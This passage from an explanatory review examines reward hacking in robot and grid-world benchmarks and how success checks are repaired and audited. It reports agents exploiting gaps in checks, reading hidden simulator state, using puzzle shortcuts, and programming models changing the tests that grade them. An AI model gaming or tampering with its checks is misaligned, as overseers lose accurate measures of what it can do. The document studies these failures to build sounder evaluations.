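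Counting the two programs as failures lowered the reported success rate from 100% to 96%. With added tips on moving the arm and gripper, FAEA was credited with all 50 tasks, so both tasks can apparently be done acceptably. Tsui and colleagues infer that powerful agents will try any path to success if nothing stops them. Two programs out of 50 support only the weaker claim that an agent sometimes uses a method its designers did not want.

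### Gaps, information and tampering

People often use "reward hacking" for three different problems, which need different remedies:

| What the agent does | Example with a key and a door | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits a gap in the check | It opens an unlocked door when the task was to open the locked one, and the check accepts any open door | A check that identifies the right door |
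| Reads information it was not meant to have | It looks up the position of a key in a room it cannot see | An interface that withholds the position |
| Alters what the check reads | Its code changes `env.carrying` without the agent picking up the key | A simulator and check that the agent's code cannot change |

The brick and the restated labels are cases of a gap in a check. So is the bottle that rolled into the accepted region after a policy knocked it off the table, although nobody had trained that policy to exploit the check. The boat exploited a gap between the score and the race, and the hand exploited a gap in what the human judges could see. FAEA's use of internal state belongs in the second row. Its exhaustive search fits none of the three rows, because it broke an expectation about how to solve the task. The agents that collected too many keys don't fit either, because their check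 was correct and collecting the extra keys lowered their scores.

The rules of the test determine whether reading the simulator's state is a violation. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 1,156 simulated robot tasks for programming agents. In one setting, the agent may read the full simulator state and restart without limit. In another, it has only the robot's sensors and usually cannot restart. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 77% of 391 tasks in the first setting and 30% of the same tasks in the second.

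Both the information and the restarts contribute to that difference. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports related runs in which the agent's baseline success rate was 28%. Access to the exact state of every object raised it to 45%, and unlimited restarts without that access raised it to 53%. An agent that secretly read the object states could therefore appear much better at working from sensors than it is.

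Agents can also benefit from help that the rules allow. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) finds that the model succeeds more often on established robot benchmarks when it can consult the benchmarks' demonstrations and take extra steps. Its score then partly measures how well it uses that help, which a real robot might not have when facing a new task.

No agent in the robot cases here altered what the check reads. Helff and colleagues cite reports that language models in programming tasks changed the tests used to grade them. Krakovna and colleagues call this reward tampering. In 2020 they wrote that an agent in a sandboxed simulator cannot affect its own task specification, but one acting in the real world might. The claim about simulators holds for an agent that acts only through a simulated body, but a programming agent may be able to run code on the same machine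 as the simulator.

Developers now guard against such tampering in different ways. In *Embodied First Exam*, when an agent has full access to the simulator, a separate program replays its submitted movements in another container and decides whether they succeed. In *PyRUA-DataFarm* (2026), an agent specifies a task and also writes the program that solves it, and the specification forbids shortcuts such as teleporting objects or relaxing the success criterion. Running the check separately protects it even from tampering that nobody thought to forbid, but does not fix flaws in the check itself. A replay in another container would still count the upside-down brick as grasped if it used the same height check.

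### What case reports can show

One well-documented case proves that a failure can happen and often shows how, but it can't show how often. Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples by 2020, from existing lists and contributions by other researchers. Nobody counted the experiments in which agents did the task as intended, so the collection can't show whether such failures occur in one experiment in ten or one in 10,000. Song and colleagues could report rates for robot benchmarks because they re-scored every attempt each policy made.

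Failures that make a good story are also more likely to end up in collections, and retelling them makes them seem more common without adding any evidence that they are. Of the three failures that Popov and colleagues list, Krakovna and colleagues retell only the flipped brick. They also present the height of the brick's bottom face as the reward for stacking, although in the original it was the reward for grasping. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, opened a talk with the boat more than eight years after OpenAI's post.

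Researchers also seldom know the true reward for an individual attempt. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) argues that they therefore infer reward hacking from later evaluations, separate tests or anecdotes. Helff and colleagues' renaming test partly avoids this problem by giving a second verdict on every answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* goes further: it uses tasks for which a program can calculate the correct reward exactly, then introduces known faults into the check. Training on one of these faulty checks led to a lower true reward than training on the exact check in every repeated run, and the difference was statistically significant in most runs.

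### Are these just bugs?

One objection is that many of these cases are ordinary programming mistakes, which developers fix once they see them. The brick case supports this view, since the researchers measured from the wrong point, noticed the result and then trained an arm that stacked bricks reliably. Adding white lines similarly dealt with the hovering hand.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that failures caused by simulator bugs are relevant to the real world. Their example is a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. The real world has no simulator bugs, but they say the underlying problem is a false assumption by the designer, and designers of real systems make such assumptions too, often without realising it. This explains why new cases keep appearing, but it doesn't show that any particular one is hard to fix.

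The objection is weaker when nothing looks wrong. Anyone watching a video can see that a brick is upside down, but in the puzzle experiment the reward kept rising as it would in successful training, and only a second check revealed the problem. Some of GPT-5's answers in the main comparison even had the form of a rule. The boat is a different kind of exception, because the game had no bug to fix. It scored points as designed, but OpenAI had chosen the wrong measure.

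Krakovna and colleagues also expect specification mistakes to matter more as algorithms improve, because a stronger algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one would miss. The puzzle results support this only in part. GPT-5 mini used the shortcut more often when it reasoned for longer, although it also solved more puzzles properly. But GPT-5, which solved the most puzzles and so needed the shortcut less often, used it four times, while the much weaker GPT-5 nano used it 368 times.

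## Repairing a check and testing the repair

Correcting a state check often takes only a line or two of code, but tightening a lenient check may make it reject good attempts, and loosening a strict one may let bad attempts through. Song and colleagues repaired the checkers behind the 61 defects they had found, working through each checker in a fixed order, and then tested the repairs in two ways. The same procedure works for the key and door checks.

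### Measure, match, then wait

A checker measures something about the scene, tests conditions on the measurements, and determines when the result is final. Song and colleagues repair these steps in that order because each depends on the one before. They don't change the tasks or objects, and they change a numerical threshold only if the threshold itself is wrong.

On RoboTwin, the repaired checkers ignore the gripper's last command and treat an object as held while the gripper's links exert force on it, so they reject the mouse held above its stand. Measuring force also helps with the cup that stood on its coaster while the last command was 0.7. Waiting longer before giving a verdict could not have helped there, because the original checker was reading the command instead of the force.

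The next step is to compare the checker's conditions with the instruction. Song and colleagues add any condition that the instruction requires but the checker omits, such as shaking the bottle in "shake bottle", and remove any that the instruction does not mention, such as lifting two bottles at the centre of the table. Looking only for missing conditions would have left all nine of RoboDojo's false rejections in place.

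Finally, the repaired conditions must hold for one second before the attempt counts as a success. This rejects the stack of blocks that would otherwise pass while toppling, and a phone that tips over within a second of the robot placing it on its stand.

### What the two tests cover

The first test guards against repairs that make a task too hard. Song and colleagues ran the repaired checkers on 1,233 episodes by the scripted experts, and the checkers accepted all of them. To show that the repairs work, the second test requires the repaired checkers to give the correct result on the states that exposed the 61 defects. In both tests, the old and new checkers run side by side on the same attempt, and the new one only reads the simulator's state.

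With no rejections in 1,233 episodes, the true rate of rejecting the expert is probably below 0.25%, if the episodes are independent. But this is weak evidence that a checker accepts other good methods, because RoboTwin's original checkers also accepted the expert and still had 11 defects that caused false rejections.

The defect states have a different weakness because the researchers knew them when they wrote the repairs. A repair could handle the mouse 21 cm above the stand and still fail on a state that nobody has staged. Rerunning SimAudit on the repaired code would have been a harder test, but Song and colleagues do not report doing so.

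They also do not report asking people to judge the attempts whose results changed, so the corrected success rates depend on the repaired checkers classifying those attempts correctly. Successes that did not last are the most doubtful. If a policy finishes a task and then knocks the object over during the extra time the re-scoring allowed, because it received no signal to stop, it is debatable whether it failed.

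The repairs changed 205 verdicts across the five RoboTwin policies. A person could check them all by hand in under four hours, spending a minute on each video. Checking a random sample of unchanged verdicts could also reveal errors that the old and new checkers share.

### The key and the door, rewritten

The two door checks that Creus Castanyer and colleagues obtained from GPT-4o have opposite faults. `is_door_in_env_open` accepts any open door on the map, and `opened_red_door` returns true only while the agent stands in the doorway. The version below fixes both, and also tests whether the agent holds a key that fits:

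```python
class KeyAndDoor:
    def __init__(self, env, door_pos, hold=3):   # create after every reset
        self.door = env.grid.get(*door_pos)
        assert self.door.type == "door" and self.door.is_locked
        self.hold, self.steps_open = hold, 0

    def update(self, env):                       # call once after every action
        item = env.carrying
        right_key = (item is not None and item.type == "key"
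                     and item.color == self.door.color)
        self.steps_open = self.steps_open + 1 if self.door.is_open else 0
        return right_key, self.steps_open >= self.hold
```

The designer identifies the door by its position. The `assert` line stops the program if that door is not locked at reset, so the map's starting state can't make the check return true. For robot benchmarks, Chen and colleagues similarly recommend confirming before each attempt that the success condition is not already true. The counter `steps_open` goes back to zero whenever the door closes.

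The table shows the results of the old and new door checks for the instruction "open the red door", on a map where the red door should start locked. "Pass" means the check returns true at some point in the attempt, since an episode normally ends the first time its success check returns true.

| What happens | Correct verdict | `is_door_in_env_open` | `opened_red_door` | New check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
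| A purple door starts open and the agent does nothing | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| The agent opens an unlocked purple door | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| The agent opens the red door and waits outside | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| The agent opens the red door, turns aside and drops the key | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| The agent opens the red door and walks through | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
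| The agent opens the red door and closes it on the next step | Fail, if the door should stay open | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| The agent opens the red door on the last step allowed | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| The red door starts open and the agent does nothing | No valid task | Pass | Fail | Error at reset |

The new check is wrong in one row. It requires the door to be open on three consecutive steps, so it rejects an agent that opens the door too close to the time limit. A one-second rule in a robot simulator has the same problem unless the episode can run past its limit. MiniGrid doors don't close on their own, so the wait only serves to catch agents that close the door again. A designer who doesn't mind agents doing that can set `hold` to 1 to avoid the error.

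Waiting also delays any reward that depends on the check. With `hold` at 3, the DoorKey agent would get its 0.3 reward for opening the door two steps later. Since late rewards led to worse policies in Molinghen and Lenaerts' laser experiments, a designer might use a longer wait for scoring than for training.

The key check changes less. Unlike `has_key`, it ignores keys of the wrong colour. It returns false as soon as the agent drops the key, so a reward machine can still take back the reward for picking it up. The door result doesn't depend on the key, so an agent can drop the key after opening the door without losing credit for the door. The check accepts any key of the right colour because a map may have two yellow keys that both open the yellow door. If the check stored one of them at reset and tested for that object, it would return false when the agent held the other.

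The new check stores information from earlier steps, so a program that saves and reloads an episode must save that information too. Chen and colleagues found a bug of this kind in RoboCasa. After reloading a saved success, the benchmark could report a failure because the robot and objects returned to their old positions while the checker used target positions from a different scene.

A small grid world also allows a more thorough test than SimAudit's four proposals per task. One 5 × 5 DoorKey map has fewer than 600 combinations of the agent's position and direction, the key's location and the door's condition. A program could run the check on all of them and compare the results with those of a separately written rule. A robot simulator has continuous positions and speeds, so an auditor has to choose which states to try.

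### Checking how the agent did it

The door check has no condition about using the key and doesn't need one, because a locked MiniGrid door opens only for an agent carrying the right key. In a robot simulator, by contrast, an object can often reach its target in several ways, some of which the user may not have wanted.

Chen and colleagues dealt with this for the bottle that rolled into the bin by requiring the gripper to have been directly above the accepted region at some point in the 250 milliseconds before the bottle entered that region. They chose 250 milliseconds by timing how long bottles took to fall into the bin from near the table's edge, starting at heights of up to 30 cm above the table. All three accelerated versions fell to 22%, while the original policy stayed at 24%.

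They added a similar condition to "select drink", a VLABench task in which the robot takes a drink out of a fridge. The original checker tested only whether the carton had left the fridge, so it accepted a carton that the robot dropped on the way out. When the checker also required a controlled removal, the original policy's success rate fell from 35% to 31%, and one accelerated version's fell from 19% to 9%.

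However, each such condition can reject a good method that the designer didn't think of. An arm that tossed the bottle into the bin from the side would fail the new test, even if the user only wanted the table cleared. Requiring the gripper to lift the can would reject Li and colleagues' can-pushing policy. In an evaluation, this makes an inventive policy look worse than it is. In training, the agent gets no reward for the new method and will probably stop using it.

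The instruction's wording is enough to decide many of these cases. The bottle instruction is to pick the bottle up, so knocking it off the table doesn't comply. Some instructions for "place bread skillet" name the arm to use. When Chen and colleagues made the instructions name the arm used in the demonstrations and checked which arm the robot used, the success rates of all four versions of the policy fell by 7 to 15 percentage points. The same condition can also be right for one instruction and wrong for another. An instruction to place a mouse on a stand implies letting go of it, but "rotate qrcode" asks only for a rotation. Removing the release and height requirements from the "rotate qrcode" check raised the original policy's success rate from 56% to 66%.

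Sometimes the instruction needs repair. For "blocks ranking size", Chen and colleagues kept the checker and rewrote the instruction to state the full order. For "handover block", some instructions told the robot only to grab the block with its left arm, while the checker required it to pass the block to the other arm and put it down. They relaxed the checker to match these instructions, and the original policy's success rate rose from 18% to 29%. The scoring now matches the instructions, but an attempt that follows a short instruction no longer tests a handover. If a benchmark exists to measure a particular skill, adding the missing steps to the instruction is the better repair, although the researchers then have to run the policies again instead of re-scoring old recordings.

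### Separate checks for damage and unsafe conduct

A robot can follow the instruction and still break something on the way. If the success checker also required that nothing broke, it would count such a run as a failure, and the score would no longer show whether the robot could do the task. Several benchmarks instead report safety separately. *MANIGUARD* (2026) reports that one of them, OopsieVerse, uses the simulator's own damage signals. The paper also notes that many safety tests based on LIBERO check one state at a time and handle rules about order or timing poorly.

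*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh et al., 2026) checks such rules over a whole attempt. It writes each rule in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "until" and "eventually", and compiles it into an automaton that advances at every step, much like a reward machine without rewards. The 20 rules cover problems such as collisions, unstable grasps and touching clean dishes after raw food.

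Writing these rules raised the same difficulties as the key and the door. A simple rule might require a grasp to stay stable until the robot releases the object. Taken literally, this rule fails a robot that is still holding the object correctly when the recording ends. It can also pass a robot that lets the object slip, if the program mistakes the slip for a release. Huang and colleagues replaced it with two rules. One requires the object to move with the gripper for as long as the robot holds it. The other requires every drop to be a real release, except when the contact reading flickers but the object stays in the gripper.

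A robot that stands still breaks no rules, so Huang and colleagues divide violations by the number of occasions on which a rule applied, such as the number of grasps. They tested seven policies on LIBERO and five of those policies on RoboCasa365, with 50 attempts per task. On RoboCasa365, each policy broke at least one rule in 29% to 42% of its attempts. Failed attempts had more violations per occasion than successful ones, but every policy also broke rules in attempts that counted as successes. In plating and serving tasks, successful attempts had a higher rate, with about 0.10 violations per occasion compared with 0.06 overall.

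Wan and colleagues found that policies which complete more tasks are not safer. In *SafeManip*, this holds on RoboCasa365 but not on LIBERO, where the more successful policies had far fewer violations per occasion (a correlation of −0.99). The correlation on RoboCasa365 was +0.66, but with only five policies that could easily be chance. In a more convincing comparison of three ways of training the same model, success roughly tripled, from 17.8% to 54.7%, while violations per occasion stayed between 0.049 and 0.055.

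The safety rules need testing too. Huang and colleagues ran them on human demonstrations, where violations should be rare. On RoboCasa365, the rules flagged violations in 0.73% of cases for the demonstrations, compared with 6.6% for the policies. A person reviewed all 81 violations flagged in the demonstrations from both benchmarks, along with 19 cases that passed, and agreed with every result. This test has the same limit as Song and colleagues' test on expert episodes, because policies get into situations that human demonstrators avoid.

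### Judges the policy never trained against

A repaired check can still have gaps, and a policy trained on it tends to find them. To detect this, Wan and colleagues propose training the policy on one check or learned judge and keeping a panel of others out of training. For each saved version of the policy, the panel re-scores the attempts that the training judge accepted, and the developer reports how many the panel rejects. If the policy has really improved, the panel should accept those attempts too.

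They also suggest comparing the improvement from the first version of the policy to the last:

share of the gain confirmed = (gain according to the panel) / (gain according to the training judge).

A ratio near 1 means the panel confirms the gain, and a ratio near 0 means it does not. In the earlier bell example, the reported success rate would rise by five percentage points but real presses by only about one, so a panel that could recognise a real press would confirm about a fifth of the gain. Wan and colleagues advise reporting both gains along with the ratio, which becomes unstable when the gain measured by the training judge is small.

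A low ratio can also come from a weak panel. Suppose a policy truly improves from 20% to 60%, and the training check is perfect. A judge that accepts 77% of successes and rejects 77% of failures would score the two versions at about 34% and 55%, so the measured gain would be only 54% of the real one. The developer therefore needs to know the panel's error rates before interpreting the ratio. Several vision-language models may also misread the same hidden contact, and the panel would then confirm a false gain.

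In a simulator, a separately written state check can be part of the panel and avoid perception errors. It would still share the simulator's faults, such as a fan that weighs 10 grams. The developer also has to avoid using the panel to make decisions, because repeatedly picking the version that scores highest on the panel makes it another optimization target.

Nobody appears to have run this test on robots. Wan and colleagues, whose literature search ended in early July 2026, say this has been measured for language models but not for robot policies. In the language-model work they cite, training on a weak judge produced gains that an independent panel did not confirm, and the gap widened as training continued. Song and colleagues' later re-scoring comes close because it gives two verdicts on every robot attempt, but they scored finished policies and did not train one on either the original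 or the repaired checkers. The simulators, training code and repaired checkers for such an experiment already exist.
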